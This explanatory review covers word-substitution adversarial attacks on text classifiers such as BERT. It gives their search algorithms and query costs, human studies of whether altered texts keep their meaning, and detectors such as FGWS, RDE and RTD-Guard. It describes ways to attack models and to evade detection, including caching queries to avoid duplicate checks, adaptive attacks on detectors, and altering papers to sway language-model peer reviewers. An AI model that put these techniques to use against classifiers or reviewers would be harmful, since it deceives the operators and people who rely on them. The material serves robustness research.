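When Zang and colleagues relaxed the genetic attack's limits on word distance and language-model score, its success rate against BERT on SST-2 rose from 66.2% to 83.5%. But the share of successful altered texts that people still gave the original label fell from 74.5% to 56.5%, so much of the apparent gain came from texts whose correct label had probably changed.

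Morris and colleagues' re-implementations of the attacks suggest the same. Their genetic attack used a stricter language-model check than the original and succeeded on 73% of IMDB reviews against an LSTM, down from the original's 97%. Their particle swarm attack had longer lists of substitutes than the original and succeeded on 91.8% of SNLI texts against BERT, up from 78.9%. The victim models also differed, so the constraints and substitutes may not explain the whole difference.

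### Searching with a population

The search methods differ mainly in how many versions of the text they develop at once. A greedy attack works on one version. The genetic algorithm of Alzantot and colleagues works on a population of 60, and creates each one by swapping a single word:

1. It picks a word at random, favouring words that have many close neighbours in the embeddings.
2. It takes the eight nearest neighbours and keeps the four that a language model rates as the best fit for the context.
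3. It queries the victim with each of the four and keeps the one that gives the wrong class the highest score.

If the best of the 60 versions fools the victim, the attack stops. Otherwise, it creates a new generation by keeping the best version unchanged and making 59 others from pairs of existing versions. Higher-scoring versions are more likely to be chosen as parents. Each word of a new version comes from a randomly chosen parent, and the attack then swaps one more word by the same three steps. If no version has fooled the victim after 20 generations, the attack ends.

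With four queries per swap, the first generation takes up to 240 queries and each later one up to 236, so a failed attack can make almost 5,000. Many of the texts recur during the search, and Morris and colleagues found that storing earlier results made the genetic algorithm five times faster. An attacker who stores the victim's answers never needs to send the same text twice, so an operator who looks only for exact duplicates would miss the attack.

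To show that keeping a population of versions was useful, Alzantot and colleagues also tried making swaps one after another in a single version. This simpler method succeeded on 52% of IMDB reviews and changed 19% of the words, while the full attack succeeded on 97% and changed 14.7%. The simpler method also makes far fewer queries, so part of the difference may come from less searching.

The particle swarm attack also develops 60 versions of the text, called particles, for up to 20 rounds. It records the best form each particle has had and the best form any particle in the swarm has had. In each round, it copies some words from these two records into each particle and may then swap one word at random. Early on it copies mostly from the particle's own best form, which keeps the swarm varied, and later it copies mostly from the swarm's best.

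A number called velocity controls how likely a particle is to copy the word at each position. Let x be the current word, p the word at that position in the particle's own best form, and g the word in the swarm's best form. The update is

v ← ωv + (1 − ω)[I(p, x) + I(g, x)]

where I is 1 if the two words are the same and −1 if they differ, and ω falls from 0.8 to 0.2 during the search. The chance of copying is 1 / (1 + e^−v). This formula has an odd effect. If a word keeps differing from both best forms, its velocity drifts towards −2, where the chance of copying is only 12%. The swarm is therefore slow to copy exactly those words that would bring a particle closer to the best forms.

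### PWWS and its ranking

PWWS is a greedy attack like TextFooler, but it tests every word's synonyms before it ranks the words. Let S_i be the saliency of word i, which is the fall in the correct label's score when an unknown word takes its place. Let ΔP_i be the fall caused by its most effective synonym. PWWS replaces words in descending order of

H_i = [e^(S_i) / Σ_k e^(S_k)] × ΔP_i

The fraction gives more weight to salient words. The saliencies of two words in the same text differ by at most 1, so their weights differ by at most a factor of e, or about 2.7. Their ΔP values can differ by any factor, so the effect of the best synonym often decides the order.

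Suppose that in the review "The dull plot wastes a fine cast", "wastes" has a saliency of 0.48 and its best synonym lowers the score by 0.23, while "dull" has a saliency of 0.22 and its best synonym lowers the score by 0.36. Leaving out the denominator, which is the same for both, "wastes" gets e^0.48 × 0.23 = 0.37 and "dull" gets e^0.22 × 0.36 = 0.45. PWWS therefore replaces "dull" first, while TextFooler would start with "wastes".

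Ren and colleagues compared the order in which PWWS replaces words with simpler orders, using the same WordNet synonyms throughout. Against a convolutional network on IMDB, replacing words in the order they appear in the text reduced accuracy to 10.0% and changed 15.1% of the words. Ranking words by saliency alone did only slightly better, at 9.6% and 14.4%. PWWS reduced accuracy to 5.5% and changed only 3.8% of the words. As with TextFooler, a good ranking helped mainly by reducing the number of words the attack had to change.

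### What each search costs

For a text of 20 words with 10 candidates per word, TextFooler needs 20 queries to rank the words and at most 200 to test the candidates. PWWS needs about the same number at most, but it always tests all 200 candidates, even if the first replacement then fools the victim. A full greedy search needs up to 200 queries before each change.

Beam search works like the full greedy search but keeps the best b versions after each step instead of one, so it takes up to b times as many queries. A genetic algorithm with a population of 60 tests 60 × 10 = 600 candidates per generation, assuming it does not filter them first. The particle swarm, as Yoo and colleagues implemented it, scores every possible swap in every particle before choosing one at random, which makes 60 × 20 × 10 = 12,000 candidates per round.

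Population methods use the most queries because they repeat the search for each version of the text, including versions that contribute nothing to the final one. Their minimum number of queries is also high. A greedy attack on a short review may finish after a few dozen queries, before a genetic algorithm has completed its first generation.

Yoo and colleagues compared the search methods using the same candidates and constraints for each. The table shows their results against BERT with synonyms from WordNet. In the second column, p is the population size and g is the number of generations. The query counts again cover only successful attacks.

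| Search method | Queries grow with | Yelp: success (%) | Yelp: queries | Yelp: words changed (%) | MR: success (%) | MR: queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, ranked by deletion | W × T | 54.3 | 238 | 9.4 | 54.0 | 40 |
| Greedy, ranked as in PWWS | W × T | 58.2 | 395 | 6.1 | 58.2 | 71 |
| Full greedy search | W² × T | 63.2 | 1,480 | 4.8 | 59.4 | 69 |
| Beam search, b = 8 | b × W² × T | 67.3 | 9,674 | 4.5 | 65.8 | 303 |
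| Genetic algorithm | g × p × T | 62.1 | 8,257 | 6.7 | 65.6 | 1,063 |
| Particle swarm | g × p × W × T | 74.9 | 28,971 | 9.7 | 65.4 | 2,078 |

The particle swarm had the highest success rate on Yelp, but it needed about 120 times as many queries as the attack that ranks words by deleting each one. It also changed slightly more words, perhaps because some of its random swaps stay in the text without helping. On MR, beam search did just as well with about a seventh of the queries. Excluding one extreme case, the swarm made 6.3 times as many queries as beam search across the tests, and its success rate was only 1.2% higher on average.

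The genetic algorithm made more queries than beam search in 11 of 15 comparisons and had a higher success rate in only one. Yoo and colleagues also question the value of PWWS, which made more queries than the full greedy search in 8 of the 15 comparisons and succeeded less often on average. They recommend beam search for texts of a sentence or two, and ranking by deletion or a similar method for longer texts or when queries are limited.

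### What greedy search gives up

A greedy attack can miss pairs of substitutions that work only in combination. Suppose two substitutions each lower the score by 0.02 alone but by 0.50 together. A greedy attack would reject the first in favour of any synonym that lowers the score by 0.03, and would never try the pair. A genetic algorithm can keep one substitution in each of two versions of the text and later combine them. Beam search can find the pair if the first substitution is among the best b candidates, which it keeps at each step.

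Ranked attacks also do worse because they fix the order in which they change words at the start, a weakness that Liu and colleagues criticised. The full greedy search has no fixed order, and that difference accounts for about two thirds of beam search's advantage over ranking by deletion on Yelp (8.9 of 13.0 points) and a little under half on MR. The rest comes from beam search keeping eight versions of the text instead of one.

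Yoo and colleagues suggest that attacks on models like BERT may be approximately submodular, which means that each substitution tends to help less as more are made. If so, pairs of substitutions that only work together are rare, and a greedy search loses little. This would fit the small gap between full greedy search and beam search on Yelp, where keeping eight versions added about four points and took over six times as many queries.

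### Candidates or search?

The choice of candidate words and constraints can matter more than the search method. When Yoo and colleagues attacked BERT on Yelp, ranking words by the effect of deleting them, the success rate was 33.7% with embeddings under strict constraints, 54.3% with WordNet and 91.9% with HowNet. Within each of these settings, switching to another search method in their table changed the success rate by at most 21 percentage points. Each setting pairs a source of candidate words with its own constraints, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributes.

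The choice of search method matters more when the text is short but its words have many possible substitutes. On MR with HowNet, the particle swarm succeeded on 82.4% of reviews, compared with 53.6% for ranking by deletion. With the strict embeddings, the gap was less than five points because there were few substitutes to choose from.

Zang and colleagues changed the candidate words and the search method separately, so their results show how much each contributed. Their full attack, which combines HowNet candidates with a particle swarm search, succeeded against BERT on SST-2 91.2% of the time, compared with 64.6% for a PWWS attack using WordNet synonyms and a greedy search. Giving the greedy attack HowNet's candidates raised its success rate to 74.8%, and switching to the particle swarm added the other 16.4 points. The search therefore contributed more than the candidates to the 26.6-point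 gain in this test, which a comparison of only the two complete attacks could not have shown.

### Which attacks researchers still use

Ahmed, Shareen and colleagues (2025), in *destroR*, call TextFooler and BAE standard baselines and run both on five Bangla sentiment classifiers. BAE reached a success rate of 54.2%. MuRIL, a model for Indian languages in general, resisted the attacks better than models built specifically for Bangla, which the researchers had not expected.

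Adapting the attacks to Bangla is not simple, because it lacks the lexical databases and large paraphrase collections that English attacks rely on. A language model can supply candidates without a synonym dictionary. Ahmed and colleagues' word-swap attack ranks words by the effect of deleting them and fills the gaps with a multilingual model, much as BAE does with BERT. It can change at most 20% of the words and must keep a minimum sentence similarity. Their word-swap, paraphrase and translation attacks were less effective than the two older attacks but were designed to preserve meaning more carefully, so the difference may again come partly from the constraints.

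Research on English also uses the older attacks, as in the tests of defences from 2025 discussed above. New attacks still recombine parts of old ones. In 2026, Singh and colleagues introduced GAversary, which combines BERT-Attack-style guided substitutions with a genetic algorithm. It picks at random which words to change, to avoid getting stuck on a version that no single further swap improves, and uses embeddings to keep the replacements close in meaning.

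## Whether the altered texts keep their meaning

The success rates in the previous sections count every text that changed the classifier's prediction and passed the attack's automatic checks. Some of these texts no longer fit their original label. If an attack turns a favourable review into an unfavourable one and the classifier labels it negative, that label is correct, but the attack still counts as a success.

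### How a program judges similarity

To compare the old word with the new one, some attacks set a minimum cosine similarity between the two embeddings, while others set a maximum distance. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, point out that these are the same rule if all embeddings have length 1, because

|u − v|² = 2 − 2 cos θ

where u and v are the embeddings and θ is the angle between them. A minimum cosine of 0.7 is therefore a maximum distance of about 0.77.

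Because a word has only one embedding for all its senses, the word-embedding check can pass a synonym that fits the wrong sense. The sentence encoder should catch such cases, since it processes the whole sentence, but its scores are only a rough guide to meaning. On a standard set of sentence pairs, the similarity scores from TextFooler's encoder have a correlation of 0.782 with human ratings, and those from a newer encoder based on BERT reach 0.865.

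Jin and colleagues also found that the share of changed words accounts for 94% of the variation in the encoder's similarity score across their classification results. They take this to mean that both numbers are useful measures of how much a text has changed. But it could also mean that the score depends mostly on how many words the attack replaced and little on which ones. They add that the encoder is less sensitive to changes of meaning in texts of under 20 words, which include many MR reviews.

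The search makes these weaknesses worse. A good sentiment classifier changes its prediction when a review's sentiment changes, so the substitutions that lower its score most will include some that reverse the meaning. Even if the similarity checks let through only a few of these, the attack is likely to pick them.

### Bad substitutions

Jin and colleagues give examples of TextFooler's errors. In "One man shows the ransom money to the other", the attack replaced "shows" with "testify", which is close to "show" only in the sense of giving evidence. It also changed "A man with headphones is biking" to "A man with headphones is motorcycle". The part-of-speech check did not prevent this, because "biking" can be a noun as well as a verb.

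A substitution can also be harmless in one task and change the correct answer in another. In an entailment task such as SNLI, the sentence "a kid is running" follows from "a kid with red hat is running". If the attack changes the first sentence to "a girl is running", it no longer follows, because the kid might be a boy, so a model that changes its answer is correct. In a film review, replacing "kid" with "girl" would rarely change the correct answer. Neither the word check nor the sentence check takes the task into account.

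Sentiment can change too. Morris and colleagues printed ten randomly chosen attacks on MR reviews. In one, TextFooler changed "always watchable yet hardly memorable" to "always watchable yet just memorable", and BERT's prediction went from 83.9% negative to 99.8% positive. In another, a story "powerful enough to leave the screen sizzling" became "pompous enough", and BERT labelled the review negative, as many people would.

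### What human readers thought

Jin and colleagues had people check 100 altered MR reviews that fooled WordLSTM and 100 altered SNLI texts that fooled BERT. Two university-educated native English speakers did each task. They saw original and altered texts in a shuffled order, without knowing which was which, and gave each one a label and a grammar score from 1 to 5. In a separate task, they compared each altered text with its original and rated it similar (1), ambiguous (0.5) or dissimilar (0).

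| | MR | SNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Altered text got the same label as the original (%) | 92 | 85 |
| Grammar score, originals | 4.22 | 4.50 |
| Grammar score, altered texts | 4.01 | 4.27 |
| Similarity score (0 to 1) | 0.91 | 0.86 |

With only 100 texts, the true figure for MR could easily be anywhere between about 85% and 96%.

A much larger study, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023), had results fairly close to the MR result. In it, 378 people read original and altered reviews of up to 50 words from three sentiment datasets. They correctly labelled 88.8% of the originals and 85.9% of the texts that TextFooler had altered, a difference that could be due to chance.

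Other attacks did worse. Across all nine attacks in the study, people gave the correct label to only 71.9% of the altered texts. They correctly labelled 74.8% of the texts altered by PWWS, 71.1% for BERT-Attack, 63.5% for the particle swarm attack and 55.4% for BAE, which is close to the 50% expected from guessing between two labels. BAE's result is not surprising, since it chooses each replacement without using the original word, and Dyrmishi and colleagues used the TextAttack library's version, which skips the sentence check on very short texts. They also used the faster version of the genetic attack instead of the original, and people correctly labelled 84.2% of its texts, about the same as for TextFooler.

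TextFooler's altered texts keep their labels less reliably when the task depends on exact wording. *AdvExpander* (2020) reports that human accuracy on TextFooler's altered questions fell to 71.5% on QQP, where the task is to judge whether two questions mean the same thing. The drop was mostly due to poor synonyms, such as "mechanised" for "mechanical" in "mechanical engineer". One wrong noun can change a question's meaning, whereas the rest of a review can still convey the same opinion despite a few odd words.

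Keeping a text's meaning is also a stricter requirement than keeping its label, and TextFooler is much worse at it. Morris and colleagues object to asking people whether two texts are "similar", because sentences that share most of their words look similar even if they mean different things. They instead asked people how strongly they agreed that the changes "preserve the original meaning", from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack's 2.70, both below the minimum of 4 ("agree") that Morris and colleagues wanted. On average, only about five of the ten people who judged a text chose the same answer.

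*BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021) reports a similar survey covering several attacks. People generally disagreed that the new word preserved the meaning, whether they saw the original and new words alone or in context.

These results are compatible with 92% label agreement. A review whose "romantic ride" has become a "sappy motorbike" has lost some of its meaning, but readers may still be able to tell whether the critic liked the film.

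### Stricter constraints

Morris and colleagues then tested how well TextFooler would do if it had to meet human standards. They kept its search method and changed only the constraints, choosing the thresholds from surveys in which people judged pairs of words and pairs of passages. They raised the minimum similarity between words from 0.5, the value in the released program, to 0.9, and set the minimum similarity between sentences, measured with a BERT-based encoder, to 0.98. They also added LanguageTool, a grammar checker, to reject any substitution that introduced an error.

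The grammar checker found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's texts, and for 38% of the texts from TextFooler and the genetic attack combined. Many of the errors were ones people rarely make. For example, "a" or "an" before a plural noun, as in "a grates, lanky flick", appeared 20 times in the originals and 294 times in the altered versions.

The table shows the results against BERT with the original and the stricter constraints.

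| Dataset | Success, original (%) | Success, stricter (%) | Meaning score, original | Meaning score, stricter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 85.0 | 13.9 | 3.41 | 4.06 |
| Yelp | 93.2 | 5.3 | 3.05 | 3.94 |
| MR | 86.6 | 10.6 | 3.37 | 4.18 |
| SNLI | 94.5 | 7.2 | – | – |
| MultiNLI | 95.1 | 14.8 | – | – |

The success rate fell by at least 71 percentage points on every dataset. Morris and colleagues conclude that BERT is relatively robust to these attacks when the altered text must preserve meaning and grammar.

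Most of the fall came from the word threshold. Removing only that constraint raised the success rate on MR from 10.6% to 52.9%. Removing only the sentence check raised it to 28.7%, and removing only the grammar check raised it to 11.6%. An attacker could therefore run a free program to avoid most grammatical errors with almost no loss of success.

The 10.6% probably understates how often a valid attack on an MR review exists. Morris and colleagues set the thresholds at the point where people agree on average, so the stricter attack also rejects some good substitutions that fall just below. It also searches greedily through only one source of synonyms. A text can also fail the meaning test and still keep its label, which is enough for some attackers. The attacks that succeeded under the stricter rules show a real weakness in BERT. In one, changing "film" to "films" in a one-sentence review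 changed BERT's classification.

Altered texts that have lost their meaning may also make poor training data, since adversarial training gives them their original labels. Morris and colleagues repeated the experiment in which Jin and colleagues retrained BERT on TextFooler's texts. Adding these texts slightly lowered accuracy on ordinary MR reviews, while adding texts from the stricter attack slightly raised it. Over five training runs, neither set of texts made BERT significantly harder to attack on average. The results varied so much between runs that Morris and colleagues think the improvement in the earlier experiment may have come from training only one model.

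### What validity costs in queries

Jin and colleagues also ran TextFooler without its sentence-similarity check. On MR, the average number of queries fell from 166 to 131, and BERT's accuracy after the attack fell from 11.5% to 6.2%. On IMDB, queries fell from 1,134 to 884 and accuracy from 13.6% to 11.2%. Without the check, the attack can use stronger substitutes, so it has to replace fewer words. An attacker who cares less about preserving meaning therefore succeeds more often and sends about a fifth fewer near-copies of the text.

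The stricter attack of Morris and colleagues needs fewer queries than TextFooler with its usual constraints, as the TextAttack library implements them. On MR, the average fell from 77.0 to 27.1. Ranking the words of an average review takes about 20 queries, so the stricter attack can have had only a handful of candidates left to test. It usually failed because it ran out of acceptable synonyms.

The stricter attack still needs more queries for each success. In this comparison, the usual attack succeeded on 91.1% of the reviews and the stricter one on 10.6%. If the averages include failed attacks, the usual attack made about 85 queries per success and the stricter one about 256. Each stricter attempt gives the operator fewer near-copies to notice, but the attacker has to try nine or ten different reviews to get one past the classifier. Someone who wants to post one particular message can't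 switch to another, and will usually fail.

More searching barely helps when there are so few synonyms to choose from. With the stricter constraints, the genetic algorithm succeeded on 12.0% of the reviews, 1.4 percentage points more than TextFooler's search, but it made an average of 4,432 queries, more than 160 times as many.

### Hard-label attacks on short reviews

Hard-label attacks may also run out of queries before undoing enough of their initial random changes. Guo and colleagues checked the labels of the texts that their attack, LBA, produced against BERT, first using GPT-4o. It labelled 91.5% of the original MR reviews correctly, but only 66.2% of those that LBA had altered with at most 50 queries.

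Guo and colleagues then raised the query limits to 100 for MR and 700 for IMDB and asked ten volunteers to label 50 altered reviews from each dataset. The volunteers gave the original label to 70.4% of the MR reviews and 90.6% of the IMDB reviews. The four other hard-label attacks in the same test did worse, scoring between 62.8% and 67.5% on MR. Guo and colleagues conclude that LBA fools the model while preserving the meaning. This is plausible for IMDB but less so for MR, since random guessing would match the original label half the time. They don't report how accurately the volunteers labelled the unaltered reviews. In the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues, people labelled 89% of unaltered reviews correctly.

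These figures give a rough estimate of how many attacks are valid, meaning that they fool BERT and the review keeps its label. Of 100 MR reviews that BERT classifies correctly, LBA changes the verdict on about 94 with up to 100 queries each, and about 66 of those (70.4%) keep their label. With up to 50 queries, it changes the verdict on about 91, of which about 60 keep their label, by GPT-4o's figure of 66.2%. The same calculation for IMDB, with up to 700 queries, gives about 80 valid attacks per 100 reviews.

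With no limit on queries, TextFooler changes BERT's classification of about 87 of 100 MR reviews. If 92% of the altered reviews keep their original meaning-based label, about 80 are valid, although the 92% comes from different raters and from texts that fooled WordLSTM. With at most 100 queries, TextFooler changed the classification of only 52% of the reviews in Guo and colleagues' tests, which would give about 48 valid texts per 100 reviews at the same 92% rate. Under a tight query limit, LBA probably produces more valid texts in total, even though each one is less likely to be valid.

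The share of changed words does not explain why LBA's texts keep their labels less often. LBA changed about 12% of the words in MR reviews at this budget, while TextFooler changed about 15% when it attacked WordLSTM. Dyrmishi and colleagues also found no link between this share and whether people gave the correct label. Yet a lower share of changed words counts for half of the score LBA uses to judge a text's quality. Guo and colleagues include a restaurant review in which the praise "top notch" became "top buttocks" among their examples of good results.

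### Whether readers notice the changes

An altered text can keep its label and still look strange. Morris and colleagues showed people a mix of original and altered MR reviews and asked whether each was real or computer-altered. People correctly identified 57% of the reviews TextFooler had altered and wrongly judged 19% of the originals to be altered, for an overall accuracy of 69.2%. With the stricter constraints, accuracy fell to 58.8%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

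Dyrmishi and colleagues found almost the same. Their participants suspected that a computer had altered 61.5% of TextFooler's texts and 21.4% of the originals. Unclear meaning made them much more suspicious. They suspected 87% of the altered texts they rated "not clear", but only 26% of those they rated "very clear". They were less suspicious of altered texts in which they reported grammatical errors, perhaps because they expect human writers to make some.

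Changes are harder to find in longer texts. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Reviewer*, altered research papers so that language models acting as peer reviewers would give them higher scores. In a user study, 31 master's and doctoral students first saw an original paper and an altered one and had to say which was altered. They then saw a single altered paper, learned the type of attack, and looked for the altered paragraph.

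| Attack | Type of change | Picked the altered paper (%) | "Can't distinguish" (%) | Found the altered paragraph (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | synonyms | 63 | 45 | 26 |
| DeepWordBug | misspellings | 62 | 55 | 96 |
| BERT-Attack | words suggested by BERT | 50 | 72 | 8 |

The percentages of correct answers must exclude the students who said they couldn't tell, since the two figures for DeepWordBug add up to more than 100%. Only about 17 students can have given a definite answer for TextFooler, and 63% correct among so few people is not clearly better than guessing.

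The difference was much larger for finding the paragraph. Once the students knew what to look for, nearly all found the misspellings, but only a quarter found TextFooler's synonyms. Synonyms are harder to identify because an odd word might just be the writer's choice, whereas a misspelling is wrong wherever it occurs.

BERT-Attack's changes were the hardest to find, which Lin and colleagues attribute to substitutes that preserve the meaning. But their own example changes "implicit relation discovery" to "explicit relation discovery", which reads naturally and means the opposite. TextFooler's version of the same sentence keeps "implicit" but replaces "model" with "paragon" in "The model can also be used", which is much odder but less misleading.

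### Whether a spammer needs fluent text

An attacker may have no reason to care about any of this. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) argue in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?* that security research should start from what real attackers want and test attacks on real security tasks. A spammer may only need the reader to see a product and a link, so clumsy wording around them might not matter much. Morris and colleagues mention that people who download pirated documents know the files have been altered to get past a filter and don't mind, as long as they can still read them.

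Dyrmishi and colleagues reply that spam, phishing and fake news still have to work on people after they get past the filter. A phishing email in strange English may make its target suspicious, and hate speech has to remain recognisably hateful. This is a good argument against attacks that change the text's true label, since they fail for almost any attacker. It is weaker against attacks that only make the text awkward, because many people already overlook awkward writing online, and a spammer who sends thousands of messages can succeed even after losing most readers.

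A spammer who accepts awkward wording can loosen the constraints, so that the attack succeeds more often and takes fewer queries. An attacker with a single important text can read each version before posting and discard any that has lost its meaning. This attacker might not need a program to choose the words. *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021) found that people can write many successful substitutions that preserve the meaning. The texts people wrote read no more naturally than those of the best algorithms, but people found them far more efficiently.

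## Detecting an adversarial text by inspecting it alone

A stateless detector judges each text without comparing it with earlier ones. It runs alongside the victim model and flags texts that seem altered, so that the operator can reject them or pass them to a human moderator. On reviews and news items of 40 words or more, several detectors flag over 95% of the texts that TextFooler has altered, but they also flag 10% of harmless ones. The detectors that researchers have tested on single sentences do much worse on them.

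### The traces an attack leaves

Synonyms tend to be rarer than the words they replace. Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues (2020), in *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples*, measured this for attacks on RoBERTa, which has the same design as BERT. In IMDB reviews, a typical word that PWWS replaced occurred about 1,000 times in the training data, and a typical substitute about 80 times. The gap was even wider when they replaced random words with random synonyms from WordNet, so it seems to come from synonym substitution itself rather than from the search for synonyms that fool the model. In a preliminary test, the attacks became much weaker when substitutes had to be as common as the original word, because few candidates were left.

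Substitutes also tend to fit their context badly, which raises the text's perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts each word from the words before it. In *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Yoo, Jang and colleagues (2022) used perplexity under GPT-2 as a simple detector. With the threshold set to flag 10% of harmless texts, it flagged 76% of the AG News items that TextFooler had altered to fool BERT, but only 49% of the IMDB reviews, perhaps because a few odd words matter less in a long text. It flagged under a third of BAE's texts on either dataset, which makes sense because BAE chooses words that fit the sentence.

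The classifier's label for an altered text also depends heavily on the substituted words. In *That Is a Suspicious Reaction!*, Mosca, Rando-Ramirez and colleagues (2022) give the example of a film review that includes the phrases "the worst trash" and "a sick joke". Hiding "worst" makes the classifier less confident, but it still labels the review negative. When an attack changes the phrases to "the tough trash" and "a silly joke", the classifier labels the review positive, but hiding either "tough" or "silly" makes the label negative again. Most attacks stop as soon as the label changes, so the altered text is just past the boundary between two classes, and undoing one substitution can be enough to move it back.

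### What a detector needs

Some detectors need samples of adversarial texts to train on, and may fail on attacks that produce different kinds of text. Some need the victim model's gradients or internal representations. Others need to query the victim model many times for each text they check. Zhu and colleagues sort existing detectors by these requirements and argue that a practical detector should avoid all of them.

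This matters most to a business that rents its classifier as a remote service, because it cannot see inside the model and may pay for every query. An operator who runs their own model can see its internals and produce attack samples with a free library such as TextAttack, and extra queries take only computing time.

### Replacing rare words

Mozes and colleagues turned their finding about rare words into a detector called FGWS, for frequency-guided word substitutions. Let F_c(X) be the score that the victim gives class c, where c is the class it predicts for the text X. The detector works as follows:

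1. It finds the words in X that occur in the training data less often than a threshold δ.
2. It looks up similar words for each of them in WordNet and in a set of embeddings, and substitutes the most common one if that is more common than the word in the text.
3. It queries the victim with X and with the new version X′, and flags X if F_c(X) − F_c(X′) > γ.

In one example, PWWS changed "smart sweet" to "impertinent odoriferous" in a favourable description of a romantic comedy, and RoBERTa labelled it negative with 56.3% confidence. FGWS replaced the two words with the more common "smart" and "sweet", which happened to restore the original exactly. RoBERTa then labelled it positive with 99.9% confidence, so the negative score fell by about 0.56.

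On IMDB, Mozes and colleagues report that FGWS flagged 76% of the texts from PWWS and 82% of those from the genetic attack, with a false positive rate of 9.3%. On the single-sentence reviews of SST-2, it flagged 66% and 57% respectively, with a false positive rate of 11.4%. FGWS needs only two queries and a list of word frequencies. Zhu and colleagues classify it as needing no attack samples, though Mozes and colleagues used texts from a simple attack to choose δ.

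FGWS is weak against attacks whose substitutes are not especially rare. Yoo, Jang and colleagues tested it on BAE's attacks on BERT. At a false positive rate of 10%, it flagged 62% of the altered IMDB reviews and 35% of the altered SST-2 reviews.

### Hiding each word in turn

Mosca and colleagues hide the words of a text one at a time and measure how clearly the victim still favours its original prediction. Their score, the word-level differential reaction or WDR, uses logits, which are the raw scores that a network converts into probabilities. If L_k(X∖w) is the logit for class k when an unknown-word marker replaces the word w, and c is the class predicted for the whole text, then

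WDR(w) = L_c(X∖w) − max L_k(X∖w), taking the maximum over all classes k other than c.

A negative value means that hiding the word changes the verdict. These are the values for the review in their example:

| Hidden word | Original review (predicted negative) | Altered review (predicted positive) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 6.89 | 4.02 |
| "worst" / "tough" | 3.43 | −3.64 |
| "sick" / "silly" | 6.76 | −2.75 |
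| "absolutely" | 6.86 | 0.79 |

Even hiding "absolutely", which the attack had not touched, removes most of the altered review's margin.

The difference between two logits equals the logarithm of the ratio between the corresponding probabilities. A business that rents its classifier can therefore calculate WDR from the probabilities it receives, without access to the model's internals.

The detector sorts a text's WDR values and passes them to a second classifier of decision trees, which labels the text as original or adversarial. Mosca and colleagues trained it on 1,500 original IMDB reviews and 1,500 that PWWS had altered to fool DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. It flagged 94% of the PWWS texts in the test set and, without retraining, 97% of TextFooler's and 96% of BAE's. In a separate test at its usual threshold, it flagged about 10% of unaltered reviews.

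The detector was much less useful on the one-sentence reviews of MR. It flagged 85% of the PWWS texts, but its F1 score was only 74%. F1 combines the share of adversarial texts flagged with the share of flagged texts that are adversarial. Half the test texts were adversarial, so these figures mean that the detector also flagged roughly 45% of the harmless reviews. The classification of a short review often depends on one or two words, even when the review is unaltered.

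WDR also runs the victim model once for every word. TextFooler's ranking stage does almost the same thing, so checking a 215-word review takes as many queries as the attacker used to rank its words.

### Comparing a text with the training data

Yoo, Jang and colleagues try to detect altered texts using the victim model's internal representation of them. Just before BERT classifies a text, it represents the text as a list of 768 numbers. Their method, robust density estimation (RDE), learns where the training texts of each class usually lie in this 768-dimensional space and flags a new text if it lies somewhere unusual for its predicted class.

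For each class c, the method fits a normal distribution with mean μ_c and covariance matrix Σ_c, which describes how widely the texts spread in each direction. The density at a point z is proportional to e^(−D/2), where

D = (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ_c⁻¹ (z − μ_c).

D is a squared distance that gives more weight to directions in which the training texts vary little. Estimating Σ_c directly in 768 dimensions is unreliable, because the texts hardly vary in some directions and a few outliers distort the result. RDE therefore reduces the representation to 100 dimensions, then fits the distribution to slightly more than half of the training texts, those that lie most tightly together. This takes about 25 seconds and uses no adversarial texts. Checking a text then takes a single run of the model.

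At a false positive rate of 10%, RDE flagged 97% of the IMDB reviews that TextFooler had altered to fool BERT, 94% of BAE's and 88% of PWWS's. It flagged 99% of the reviews from Morris and colleagues' stricter version of TextFooler, so choosing closer synonyms did not hide the attack. On SST-2, it flagged only 66% of TextFooler's texts and 48% of BAE's.

Yoo, Jang and colleagues also tested an adaptive attacker, who knows how the detector works and keeps replacing words after the classifier's label has changed, to move the text deeper into the wrong class. They measured detection by AUC, the chance that the detector scores a random adversarial text as more suspicious than a random harmless one. For TextFooler against BERT, RDE's AUC fell from 97.7% to 94.7%, but the extra substitutions made the attack slightly easier for FGWS and the perplexity detector to find. Against RoBERTa, the average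 number of queries rose from 625 to 786. An attacker with full access to the model could evade RDE, but only by making the text so ungrammatical and different from the original that a person or another detector would probably notice.

### RTD-Guard

RTD-Guard, which Zhu and colleagues introduced in 2026, looks for words that seem out of place and then checks whether the classifier's prediction depends on them. It finds these words with the discriminator from ELECTRA, a pair of networks trained together. The generator fills gaps in ordinary text with plausible words, and the discriminator learns to tell which words were replaced. Word-substitution attacks also replace words with plausible alternatives, so Zhu and colleagues use the discriminator without further training.

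For a text X, the detector takes four steps:

1. The discriminator gives each token, which is a word or part of a word, a probability of being a replacement.
2. RTD-Guard masks the five tokens with the highest probabilities, which gives a new text Xᵐ.
3. It queries the victim with X and Xᵐ and calculates S = [F_c(X) − F_c(Xᵐ)]², where c is the class predicted for X.
4. It flags X if S is greater than 0.09.

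Zhu and colleagues square the difference to amplify large shifts, but a threshold of 0.09 on S flags the same texts as a threshold of 0.3 on the size of the shift. Squaring also hides the direction of the change, so RTD-Guard would flag a text even if masking made the victim much more confident in its prediction, although undoing an attack should not have that effect.

In one example, BERT correctly assigned a news item about an email scam to science and technology with a score of 0.97. An attack changed "fraud squad chief" to "hoax battalion leiter", and BERT then assigned the item to world news with a score of 0.54. RTD-Guard masked all or part of each substitute, along with the harmless word "chief" in the headline, and BERT gave science and technology a score of 0.96. The world news score was therefore at most 0.04, a fall of at least 0.50, so S is at least 0.25.

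The discriminator does not have to find every substitution. In a heavily altered sports report, it missed that "decorating" had replaced "medal" and "bicycles" had replaced "cycling", but masking five other tokens returned the report to the sports class with a score of 0.98.

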